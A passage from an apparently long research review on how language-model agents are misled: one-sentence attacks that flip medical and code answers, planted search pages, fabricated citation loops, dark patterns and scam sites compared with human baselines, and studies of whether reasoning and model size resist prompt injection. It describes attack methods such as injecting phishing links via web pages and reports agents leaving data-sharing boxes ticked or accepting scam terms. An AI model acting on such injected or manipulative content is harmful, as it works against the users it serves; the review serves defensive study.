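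| DeepSeek-R1-32B (distilled) | 71.3% | 76.7% | 40.3% | 55.3% | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.6% | 63.4% | 37.9% | 55.5% | 80.4% | 45.4% |

The 18 models are less varied than they may appear. The DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further, so all ten open models descend from either Alibaba's Qwen or Microsoft's Phi. Hu and colleagues didn't test Claude, Gemini or Llama.

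### When one sentence is enough

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for such a reversal. They assume that a model gives each possible answer a score and that each inference adds to or subtracts from the scores. Let γ be the correct answer's lead over a rival, d the amount that one inference contributes to this lead, and η the largest share of the inference's strength that a true sentence can remove. Weakening that inference can put the rival ahead only if

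η × d > γ.

Suppose the answer "vulnerable" scores 5 points and "safe" scores 3, so "vulnerable" leads by 2. One inference contributes 3 points to that lead. If a true sentence can remove 80% of the inference's strength, the lead falls by 2.4 and the answer changes. If it can remove only half, the lead falls by 1.5 and the answer stays the same.

The condition follows from the assumption that scores add up, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure γ, d or η in any model, so it doesn't show that the models work this way. But it makes clear that an answer with a small lead is easy to overturn, which matters when interpreting the code results.

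### Guesses and repeated attempts

Many models could barely do the code task. The open models averaged 54.4% on a balanced test, where always answering "safe" would score 50%. Qwen2.5-7B cleared 471 of the 500 safe programs but identified only 31 of the 500 vulnerable ones. It mostly answered "safe" whatever the code contained, so changing its correct answers didn't require overcoming any reasoning.

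A rough calculation shows how many correct answers may have been guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, which gives

k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

At 54.4% accuracy, k is 8.8%, so about 84% of the correct answers would be lucky guesses. GPT-5.4 was 68.9% accurate, so 45% of its correct answers would be guesses. Attacks overturned 36.6% of its correct answers, and all of those could have been guesses. For GPT-4.1, about 47% of the correct answers would be guesses, but attacks overturned 82.8%, so the overturned answers can't all have been guesses.

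Repeated attempts also raise the success rates. In the medical task, attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded 18.6% of the time with only the first of the ten sentences, and 57.8% of the time when success with any of the ten counted. Some of this increase may be chance, because Hu and colleagues recorded each model's initial answer only once, and some models' answers vary when they receive the same question again. If a model changed its answer in 5% of independent repeats, ten repeats would produce at least one changed answer for about 40% of questions, even without an attack.

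Two control conditions help separate these effects. One used a similar qualification but aimed it at an inference that didn't affect the answer. The other only restated a detail of the evidence. Each condition had three attempts on the same 100 cases per task, with Luna as both attacker and target.

| Added sentence | Medical answers overturned | Code answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifies an important inference | 55% | 37% |
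| Qualifies an unimportant inference | 27% | 21% |
| Restates a detail | 11% | 28% |

In the medical task, the attack worked five times as often as the restatement. Every condition had the same number of attempts, so repetition can't explain the difference. In the code task, the attack overturned 37% of Luna's correct answers and restating a detail overturned 28%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.136). The second figure suggests that many of those answers were already fragile.

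The controls therefore address the objections only for Luna and only in the medical task. They don't cover the open models, for which guessing is the bigger problem. The blind attempts are more useful for those models, since they used a single sentence against each model. In the medical task, they overturned 26.8% to 56.7% of correct answers across the ten models. A single restatement overturned 4.7% of Luna's. Unless the other models' answers are far less stable than Luna's, most of the medical effect is probably real.

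Some of the sentences may not have been as harmless as the design requires. A judge found that 12% of the successful medical sentences and 4% of the successful code sentences lacked support in the source, so those cases may involve a false premise. Leaving them out lowers Luna's best-of-ten rates only to about 53% for medical sentences and 55% for code sentences, but the judge was Luna itself, and it counted reasonable interpretations as supported.

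Even a fully supported sentence may imply something by being included. If a colleague reviews a program and comments only that its buffer is safe, you might reasonably conclude that they found nothing worse. A model that reads an analyst's note this way isn't being illogical, although it should still notice the flaw in the code. This objection is weaker for the medical task, where the added sentence was just another line in the abstract.

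### Models trained to reason

Hu and colleagues compared five models trained to reason at length with similar models that had no such training. In the medical task, attacks succeeded more often on the reasoning model in all five pairs. The distilled DeepSeek models were 21 to 28 percentage points more vulnerable than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The difference was 22 points for the small Phi model and 5 for the larger one. These results suggest that the problem is not simply too little reasoning.

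Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. With one blind attempt, the gap between the DeepSeek and Qwen models shrinks to 9 to 14 points. The larger Phi models were equally vulnerable to the first sentence, at about 23% each, and differed only as the attacker tried more sentences. That would also happen if the reasoning model's answers varied more between attempts. In the code task, both Phi reasoning models were about 8 or 9 points less vulnerable than their counterparts.

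The models in each pair also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. It is still evidence against the idea that training a model to reason will reliably prevent wrong inferences.

### A true answer to a different question

*Lazy Grounding* also tests wrong inference. It misled search agents with correct answers to slightly different questions from the ones users asked. For example, a planted page might give the number of albums a singer released from 2001 to 2009 when the user asked about 2000 to 2009.

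The researchers tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of 100 questions, three times with the planted pages and three times without. On every set, all three models sometimes gave the neighbouring answer, in 5% to 36% of runs. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. On one set of difficult search questions, it fell by 17.3 points for Tongyi, 12.3 for GPT-5 mini and 3.3 for Gemini.

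Guessing is less of a problem here than in the code task, because the agents gave one particular wrong answer. Tongyi switched to the neighbouring answer on 20.7% of the questions in the same difficult set that it had answered correctly without the planted pages. The rate was 19.0% for GPT-5 mini and 6.7% for Gemini. The rates were higher on questions the models had got wrong without those pages, at 41.3%, 30.5% and 10.4% respectively.

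Some cases may still involve a false premise, because three people who checked 40 of the neighbouring answers could verify only 34 as correct for the altered question. They confirmed that all 40 were wrong for the user's question. The researchers also don't report how often the models gave the neighbouring answer without planted pages.

GPT-5 mini's use of neighbouring answers fell from 20.7% to 14.3% when it was told to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported and to keep the original question fixed, so at least some of its errors were avoidable. Planted pages raised Gemini's accuracy on one set from 43% to 52.3%, and in at least one example it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one.

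### Misinformed or led in circles

An agent can also waste effort without believing a wrong answer. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from false beliefs. In the first of its two tests, an agent judged whether a claim was true using ten search results, some fabricated. The test counted wrong verdicts and left out cases in which the agent declined to decide.

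The second test used a snapshot of 9,878 real scientific papers and their references. Zhan and colleagues added fake papers that cited one another in a circle. An agent researching a topic could open a fake survey, follow its references and end up where it began. The researchers counted how often an agent opened at least one fake paper. The table shows the results for the original five models, followed by five newer ones.

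| Model | Wrong verdicts with half the results fabricated | Runs that reached a fake paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

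Even a careful reasoner might reach the wrong verdict when half the results are fabricated, so testing models with only one fabricated result in ten is a better test of their reasoning. In that condition, the original five models gave wrong verdicts 40% of the time on average, ranging from 29% for Claude to 71% for Qwen, compared with an average of 8% when all the results were genuine. The models could usually reach the right verdict from genuine results and their own knowledge, but one false passage was often enough to change it.

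Llama's 5.6% in the second test is misleading because only 8 of its 450 runs retrieved a paper and followed a reference, and 7 of those 8 reached a fake paper. Of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that did both, 51% reached a fake paper, twice the model's overall rate.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and avoiding navigation traps are separate abilities, and that models strong in one are often weak in the other. The table doesn't support the second claim. Apart from Llama, the models that resisted false content better also tended to avoid the traps better. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.8 for the other four older models and 0.5 for the five newer ones. These figures are very uncertain with so few models, but neither is evidence of a trade-off.

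Opening a fake paper isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, because an agent often has to read a paper to judge it. Returning to one is harder to excuse. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 58% of runs, Qwen2.5 in 54%, GPT-4o in 42% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 4%. Agents returned two or more times in fewer than 1% of runs, partly because they had only ten tool calls. They were still trying to review the literature as the user had asked, so the test measures poor navigation more than losing track of the user's goal.

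### Which failures appear across model families

The evidence is broadest for false premises. Fabricated sources misled nearly all of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested and all ten that Zhan and colleagues tested. But accepting a false premise is a failure of reasoning only when the agent had good reason to doubt it, and most of these experiments don't measure whether it did. The test with one fabricated result in ten comes closest to measuring this, and it covered models from five developers.

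Wrong inference is the clearest failure of reasoning, and it also appears in several model families. *Lazy Grounding* found it in models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, and the blind medical test by Hu and colleagues found it in OpenAI, Qwen and Phi models. These results support a modest version of claim 4, that models from different developers sometimes draw conclusions their evidence doesn't justify. But the rates vary too much to suggest that all models have the same limit. In the difficult set, Tongyi adopted the neighbouring answer three times as often as Gemini on questions they had first answered correctly.

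Misattribution also occurs in several model families, as the work on role confusion showed, but it may happen because models neglect role tags rather than because they reason badly. The evidence that models lose track of the user's goal is weaker. Gupta and Tembey measured a shift of attention away from the user's request, but this could be a result of an attack's success rather than its cause.

None of these studies tests whether models from different families fail on the same items more often than chance would predict. Zhan and colleagues report only each model's overall rates, and Shah and Ozgur tested a single family. Hu and colleagues come closest, with an experiment in which Luna, Phi-4 and a distilled DeepSeek model debated their answers. Before the debate, they took cases that all three models had answered correctly and added sentences that had already fooled Luna. All three then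 gave the same wrong answer in at least 83 code cases. Hu and colleagues don't report how many cases they drew these from, so we can't tell whether 83 is more than chance would produce. The two open models were also close to guessing on that task.

The debate introduced more errors than it corrected. Hu and colleagues chose 232 cases in which the majority was initially right and 232 in which it was wrong. After the models read one another's answers and reasons, 55 of the correct majorities became wrong and 11 of the wrong ones became correct. All three models had read the same misleading sentence, and the discussion added no new evidence, only more opinions about what they had already read.

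## Manipulative page design and the comparison with people

Dark patterns help test the explanations in the last two sections. A box the shop has already ticked contains no instruction, so role confusion can't explain why an agent leaves it ticked. Companies designed these patterns to work on people, so we can also compare agents with people. If people fall for the same pages just as often, the weakness isn't unique to language models.

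### Types of dark pattern and how often they work

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) sorts dark patterns into six types. Its benchmark has 700 tasks, 600 on websites generated by language models and 100 on archived copies of real pages. Agents and people can avoid every pattern and still complete the task. The table shows how often people and six agents fell for each type on the generated sites.

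| Type | Examples | People | Six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Preselected premium shipping; fees that appear only at checkout | 54.5% | 50–86% |
| Obstruction | A subscription that is easy to start and laborious to cancel | 44.0% | 86–100% |
| Forced action | An account that the shop wrongly presents as compulsory | 33.8% | 46–72% |
| Misdirection | A double negative; a refusal button worded to cause guilt | 23.3% | 47–66% |
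| Urgency | A countdown timer; a claim that stock is running out | 22.7% | 50–88% |
| Social proof | A message that many others are viewing the product | 17.7% | 60–94% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the generated patterns from descriptions and pictures of real ones, and human checkers reduced 1,990 candidates to 600. Each agent attempted each task ten times, with at most 15 steps per attempt. "Simple" in the next table is the researchers' own basic agent software.

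| Model | Software | Completed generated tasks | Fell for generated patterns | Fell for real patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Simple | 19.6% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simple | 23.7% | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple | 24.0% | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | Simple | 26.2% | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Magnitude | 20.8% | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| o3 | Browser Use | 36.5% | 59.6% | 55.0% |
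| People | – | 81.0% | 31.0% | 33.4% |

The agents completed at least 98.7% of the generated tasks when the researchers removed the dark patterns, so the tasks themselves weren't too hard. A run can count as both completed and deceived, for example if the agent buys the right flowers but with shipping the user didn't want.

The human figures come from 200 people recruited online, who made 600 attempts on the generated sites and 1,000 on the real pages. Nobody had told them about the dark patterns. They weren't spending their own money, which may have made them less careful than usual.

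Cuvin and colleagues conclude that susceptibility depends much more on the model than on the agent software, but some of their smaller tests don't fit this well. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 46.6% of patterns in Anthropic's own computer-use agent, compared with 68.3% in Magnitude, though it also failed 27.6% of its 60 tasks in other ways. GLM-4.5V, an open model, fell for 65% of patterns when it received labelled screenshots and 45% with only the accessibility tree.

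In another small test, the researchers changed the web address they gave GLM-4.5V. The model fell for 66.7% of the manipulative patterns when given an ordinary shop's address, and 65% when the address contained a warning that the site was evil and trying to trick the visitor, which would have made a careful reader suspicious.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Cuvin and colleagues also report that dark patterns work better on more capable models. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and varied the amount of reasoning for Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the lowest possible share of runs in which the model was deceived, counting only runs in which it completed the task or fell for the pattern.

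| Model and setting | Completed | Fell for the pattern | Share deceived, leaving out runs that did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 11.7% | 43.8% | At least 79% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 11.5% | 58.8% | At least 84% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 23.2% | 72.6% | At least 76% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 38.6% | 73.7% | At least 74% |
| Gemini, 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4% | 38.5% | At least 70% |
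| Gemini, 2,048 tokens | 38.5% | 57.7% | At least 60% |
| Gemini, 16,384 tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% | At least 73% |
| o3, low effort | 41.8% | 67.2% | At least 67% |
| o3, high effort | 40.4% | 70.2% | At least 70% |

The smallest Qwen model neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern in at least 44.5% of runs. Gemini did neither in at least 45% of its runs with the shortest reasoning. Many of these runs may have ended before the dark pattern mattered, so incompetence may have looked like robustness. The clear rise disappears when we leave these runs out. The last column contains only lower bounds, so it doesn't show that larger models are as easy to deceive as smaller ones. But the rise from 43.8% to 73.7% may mostly reflect larger models' ability to get further through the task.

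One example suggests that longer reasoning can do harm. The task was to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that one air fryer would soon be gone. With 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini dismissed the message as "classic marketing" and bought a different one. With 16,384 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but later decided the message might point to a good product and bought the advertised one. This is a single case, and o3's rate hardly changed with reasoning effort.

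### What warnings change

Cuvin and colleagues describe three common failures in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents never mentioned the manipulative pattern. Others believed it, for instance by treating a fake discount as a sign of quality. A third group recognised the trick but then reasoned badly. One of these agents correctly worked out that answering "yes" to a double negative would allow data sharing, wrote that it didn't want this, and answered "yes" anyway. In the previous section's terms, believing the discount is accepting a false premise, and answering "yes" is a wrong inference.

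The researchers then tried two defences on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agent's instructions lowered the average rate by 12 percentage points. Telling the agent which type of pattern was on the page and how to avoid it lowered the rate by 28.6 points. The agents still fell for 39 to 50% of patterns, more than people who had received no warning.

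That second result depends on perfect detection, because the software always supplied the correct pattern type. When the researchers tested the same four models as detectors, each found the pattern in only 63 to 73% of tasks, so recognizing a pattern is a separate problem from acting on that recognition.

### Why better agents fell more often

Ersoy and colleagues built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal to test agents on. Six agents, all using GPT-4o, each attempted 88 combinations of task and pattern three times. The 41% reported earlier is the average over these attempts, but the agents differed widely.

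| Agent | Fell for the pattern | Completed the task and fell | Completed it without falling | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72.3% | 40.5% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Browser Use | 69.3% | 46.2% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| Do Browser | 46.2% | 29.5% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 31.4% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 14.9% | 5.0% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 12.1% | 8.3% | 21.6% | 66.3% |

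Agents that completed more tasks also fell for more patterns. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which the three weakest agents had neither completed the task nor fallen for the pattern. In most, the agent had stalled, or had given up before the pattern could work.

However, incompetence may not be the whole explanation. Among completed tasks, Browser Use fell for the pattern in 77% and WebArena in 22%. Perhaps the weaker agents completed mainly tasks in which the pattern was easy to avoid. The 50 recordings can't be used to check this because they contain no completed tasks.

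The choice of model made less difference. Across Browser Use, Skyvern and Agent-E, the average rate was 65.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51.3% with GPT-4o, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. GPT-4o had the highest rate of any pairing when run in Skyvern and the lowest when run in Agent-E, so the order of the models depends on the software around them. GPT-4o also did neither in 31.7% of runs, compared with 14.9% for Gemini, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to a lack of competence.

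### Do people fall as often?

DECEPTICON suggests that agents are about twice as easy to manipulate as people, but a second benchmark, *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), found almost no difference. *SusBench* used a browser extension to add dark patterns to 55 live shopping, travel and media websites. Five agents attempted 313 tasks, and 29 people each did 10 to 20 of them. Most of the people (25 of 29) believed the patterns were part of the websites.

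Several of the same models took part in both benchmarks. The table shows how often they fell for a dark pattern.

| | DECEPTICON, generated sites | SusBench |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0% or 37.6%, depending on the software |

People fell for about a third of the patterns in both tests, while the models' rates were about twice as high in DECEPTICON. SusBench is too small to rule out a gap of several points between people and agents, but a gap of 40 points would have been easy to detect.

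*Don't Click That* (2026), which introduces another dark pattern benchmark, attributes DECEPTICON's high rates to forced choices, in which an agent either succeeds or falls for the trick. An agent in ordinary use may never encounter the trick. For the four Simple agents, the rates of success and of falling for the trick add up to 97 to 99%, although these agents had up to 15 steps rather than a single choice. But SusBench also put each pattern on the route to the goal, and its rates leave out runs in which the agent never responded to the pattern. Forced exposure therefore can't explain why DECEPTICON's rates differ from SusBench's.

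Agent software doesn't seem to be enough to explain the difference between the DECEPTICON and SusBench results either. o3 fell for 59.6% of DECEPTICON's patterns in Browser Use, which three of the SusBench agents also used. The most likely remaining explanation is that the two benchmarks' patterns differ.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a third human baseline in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built a website for each of 16 dark patterns and tested six agents and 22 people. People working alone fell for 28% of the patterns on average. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running in Browser Use, each fell for 6 of the 16, or 38%. OpenAI's Operator fell for none, if we count pausing to ask the user as avoidance. These results are closer to SusBench's than to DECEPTICON's, but 16 patterns are too few to measure a small gap between agents and people.

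All three baselines may overstate how well people in general resist dark patterns. The SusBench participants had a median age of 25 and shopped online at least once a week, and earlier research found that older and less educated people fall for some dark patterns more often.

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira and colleagues attribute the success of their attacks to a limit in models' contextual reasoning. That explanation would be more convincing if people easily saw through such pages, but people fell for about a third of dark patterns in every study. However, a visitor's comment that imitates a system notice is a different kind of manipulation, and none of these studies showed one to people. Most people might well ignore it.

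### Do people fall for the same patterns?

In SusBench, people and agents mostly had difficulty with the same types of trick. The comparison by type matters because two groups can be fooled equally often by different tricks. Both avoided false hierarchy, in which the unwanted option is the more prominent button, almost every time. Both usually missed hidden information, such as an extra fee that appears only after a click. People avoided it 18% of the time and agents 8 to 15%. The rank correlation between people and each agent across the nine types, calculated from the published averages, is between 0.78 and 0.93.

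For DECEPTICON, by contrast, the same calculation gives correlations between people and each agent of −0.20 to 0.26 across the six types, so the types that fooled people most were not the ones that fooled agents most. Correlations among the four Simple agents were much higher, from 0.77 to 1. Six types are too few for a precise estimate, but this is the best evidence here of a weakness that models share and people don't.

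Much of the disagreement comes from social proof. In DECEPTICON, it fooled people least, but it fooled agents nearly as often as obstruction did. In the other two studies, agents nearly always resisted it. The wording of the tasks may matter, because a claim that a product is popular looks relevant when the user has asked for "the best" one. In the SusBench example, the claim accompanies a free trial that the user never requested, so an agent can ignore it and carry on with the task.

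The high correlations between people and agents in SusBench are across types of manipulative design, not individual pages. They could arise because some types, such as hidden fees, are hard for any reader to find. A test for a shared weakness would therefore have to compare people and agents page by page within each type, using a measure such as error consistency.

### Do people fall for the same reasons?

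Some shared failures have different causes. Two in SusBench came from what the model received rather than how it reasoned. People and agents that used only screenshots sometimes missed a faint close button on a pop-up. Browser Use rarely did, because it also reads the page's code and draws a box around the button. The same feature made it worse at avoiding disguised advertisements, because it sometimes marked the fake button but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. With Gemini or Claude, Browser Use avoided fewer than half of these advertisements, while the two screenshot-only agents avoided 84%.

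Ersoy and colleagues describe a mistake that a person could hardly make. Browser Use, working from the page's code without screenshots, opened several pop-ups and kept pressing buttons behind them, including one for a political donation. It had ignored the donation button when the page had no pop-ups.

Tang and colleagues argue that people fall for dark patterns through habit and skimming, while agents put completing the task ahead of protecting the user. One participant accepted compulsory registration as normal because other sites require it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed a preselected box for sharing data but left it selected. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% of people corrected it, but Claude 3.7 noticed the duplicate and went to checkout anyway.

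The contrast is plausible, but the evidence for it is how people and agents explained their own choices. People were interviewed after each task, Operator also gave its reasons afterwards, and the other agents wrote theirs as they worked. These explanations may not describe what caused the choices. Tang and colleagues also suggest that the two kinds of failure are linked, because agents trained on records of human browsing may learn people's clicks without the hesitation or checking behind them. In that case, models from different companies would share a weakness even if they had no common limit of reasoning.

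A newer experiment supports the idea that agents fail to act on what they can recognise. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 fraudulent websites, each with a sign of the fraud visible before the final step. On one site, for example, the terms said that a $150 deposit to a private owner would not count towards the rent. Agents using models from six companies fell for between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scams while carrying out a user's task. When the researchers instead asked whether each site was a scam, the models identified 88 to 100% of the scams and mislabelled at most 9% of legitimate sites as scams.

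The question prompts the model to look for fraud, so the gap doesn't prove that the agents had noticed the signs during their tasks. But some agents did mention suspicious terms during their tasks, then treated the user's request as permission to accept them. A one-sentence warning made the agents fall for fewer scams, but they also completed fewer tasks on legitimate sites. Wu and colleagues report no human baseline, so the 11 to 35% can't be compared with the rate for people.

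### People supervising an agent

If people and agents fail for different reasons, each might catch the other's mistakes. Tang and colleagues had their 22 participants do eight tasks alone and supervise Operator on the other eight by watching a recording. Participants could pause the recording, let it continue or skip the rest if they disagreed.

Across the 16 patterns, average avoidance was 72% when people worked alone and 85% when they supervised. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but in their figures avoidance was higher in ten, unchanged in four and lower in two.

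Some of the improvement is probably due to Operator. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are a better test of what supervision adds, because a person had to make the decision. Average avoidance on them rose from 33% to 54%, although avoidance of forced registration fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people saw each pattern in each condition, so the figures for individual patterns are very uncertain.

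The participants did better mainly because they often stopped the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They didn't become better at spotting dark patterns. They reported noticing none in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone, and several said they had looked only at the product the agent chose.

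## Whether larger models and longer reasoning resist better

Claim 5 is that the shared weakness persists as models improve. Developers have improved models in several ways at once, by making them larger, teaching them to reason before they answer and training them against known attacks. The rival explanations predict different effects from each change.

### What each explanation predicts

If agents fail because they reason badly, agents that reason better should fail less often. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) sets out the expectation that a reasoning model should examine an injected command, recognise that it doesn't belong and reject it. Better reasoning should help most against misleading evidence and dark patterns, which a careful reader can often see through.

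If role confusion is the cause, longer reasoning should help only when the model uses it to identify who wrote a text. Longer reasoning could also do harm, because a model relies on its own reasoning and may be more likely to follow a stranger's request after repeating it there.

If the cause is training, a model's resistance should depend mainly on which attacks its developer trained it against. Similar internal representations could explain why two models fail in similar ways, but we can't infer from them whether longer reasoning helps.

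Competence complicates all these predictions. An attack that requires action succeeds only if the agent both accepts the attacker's request and manages to carry it out:

success rate = share accepted × share of those carried out.

Suppose reasoning lowers the first share from 60% to 50% and raises the second from 50% to 90%. The attack's success rate then rises from 30% to 45%, even though the agent's judgement has improved.

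### Isolating one moment in an agent's run

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 models on a benchmark called b3. Most of the researchers work at Lakera, a security company, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

A test of a complete agent mixes the model's mistakes with faults in the surrounding software. Bazinska and colleagues avoided this by isolating one moment in an agent's run, which they call a threat snapshot. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software must send it everything it needs each time. A snapshot stores that input, marks where an attacker can write, and specifies how to score the model's response from 0 to 1. In one snapshot, a travel assistant has fetched several web pages and is about to write an itinerary. The attacker controls one of the pages and wants the assistant to include a phishing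 link in the itinerary.

The benchmark covers ten applications at three levels of defence: a short system prompt, a stronger one, and a short one with the same model also judging the output. The attack arrives indirectly in six applications and comes from the user in the other four.

The attacks came from an online game in which 947 players, each assigned at random to one of seven models, wrote 194,331 different attacks. Of these, 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the seven with the highest average scores for each application and level, 210 in total. They then tested every model on each application's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, which gave 3,150 responses per model. A lower average score means a model is less vulnerable.

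Switching reasoning on lowered the score of most models that can run with or without it. The exceptions were GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, two of the smallest. Bazinska and colleagues note that this result contradicts the conclusions of the Agent Red Teaming competition.

Model size had no meaningful effect without reasoning and a modest effect with it. With reasoning on, GPT-5 scored 0.28, GPT-5 mini 0.31 and GPT-5 nano 0.38 (lower is better), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.36 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.50. But Claude Sonnet 4 (0.25) did better than the larger Claude Opus 4 (0.31), and gpt-oss-120b (0.44) did about the same as gpt-oss-20b (0.45), which has about a sixth as many parameters. The most secure model was Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

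The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the differences between companies either. Claude Opus 4.1 used 381 reasoning tokens per request on average and scored 0.27, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 1,692 and scored 0.53.

More capable models were generally more secure, but the two that ranked highest on an index of agent skills, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, came 8th and 14th in security. The benchmark doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that refused too readily would look secure. In a third of the snapshots, the model also judged its own output, so part of the gain from reasoning could come from better judging.

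### More computation in OpenAI's models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. They didn't train the models against the attacks they studied. They compared each model with itself, so its size and training stayed the same.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two marks, where the attacker could write. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. For a fixed amount of effort, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

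Another test more closely resembled a web agent's work. The model received a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted commands to output a certain word. More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

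More reasoning didn't always help. Attackers who reworded a request for forbidden information until it looked innocent succeeded about as easily at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, since answering the reworded request may not break any of them.

When the attacker's instruction was to multiply by 7, a little more reasoning at first raised the attack's success rate. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some computation to follow the instruction at all, which is the competence effect described above.

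Zaremba and colleagues also found an attack that got the model to reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. They suggest that the model was stuck in unproductive loops. But difficult cases might both take longer and fail more often, so the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning caused the failures.

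Zaremba and colleagues list several abilities a model needs to resist an attack, including separating data from instructions, knowing the rules and applying them. They say their results concern only applying the rules. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt had already told the model which text to ignore. The gains show that models apply a known rule more reliably when they reason for longer, which supports the idea that some failures are lapses of reasoning. The gains provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps a model work out who wrote a text.

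### Replications and replies

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off when it reached the budget or adding the word "Wait" to make it continue.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues tested injection by adding to the data an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. Models generally resisted better when allowed to reason for longer, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of these instructions to about 75%. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests, which agrees with OpenAI's results for misuse.

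They then examined the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. By that measure, the resistance of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew, because longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. This matters for agents that can use tools while reasoning, since an attack may take effect before the model reaches its final answer. The measure is less useful for assessing judgement, because a model that writes out a forbidden answer while considering it, and then rejects it, may still count as having failed.

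Longer reasoning also made some jailbreaks more likely to succeed. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which attacks that filled the model's reasoning with harmless material succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning and at least 80% with extended reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that reasoning helps less when the information a model starts from is corrupted. In one experiment, Claude classified altered images using another model's descriptions of them. When the describing model was easily fooled by the alterations, giving Claude more time to reason didn't improve its answers.

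### Extra checks that read the same page

An agent can also use more computation by having another component check its work. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* using Agent Robustness Evaluation, which traces how an attack passes from one component of an agent to the next.

One study presents 200 hostile tasks for a set of test websites. The attacker imperceptibly altered one product image so that a captioning model described it in words the attacker chose. GPT-4o then received the caption and selected an action.

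Two versions of the agent had an added check. With reflection, an evaluator reviewed the whole attempt and could have the agent try again with advice. With tree search, the agent proposed several actions and another component scored them.

| Agent | Attack success if the check sees a clean caption | Attack success if the check sees the hostile caption |
|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 25% | 36% |
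| With tree search | 26% | 38% |

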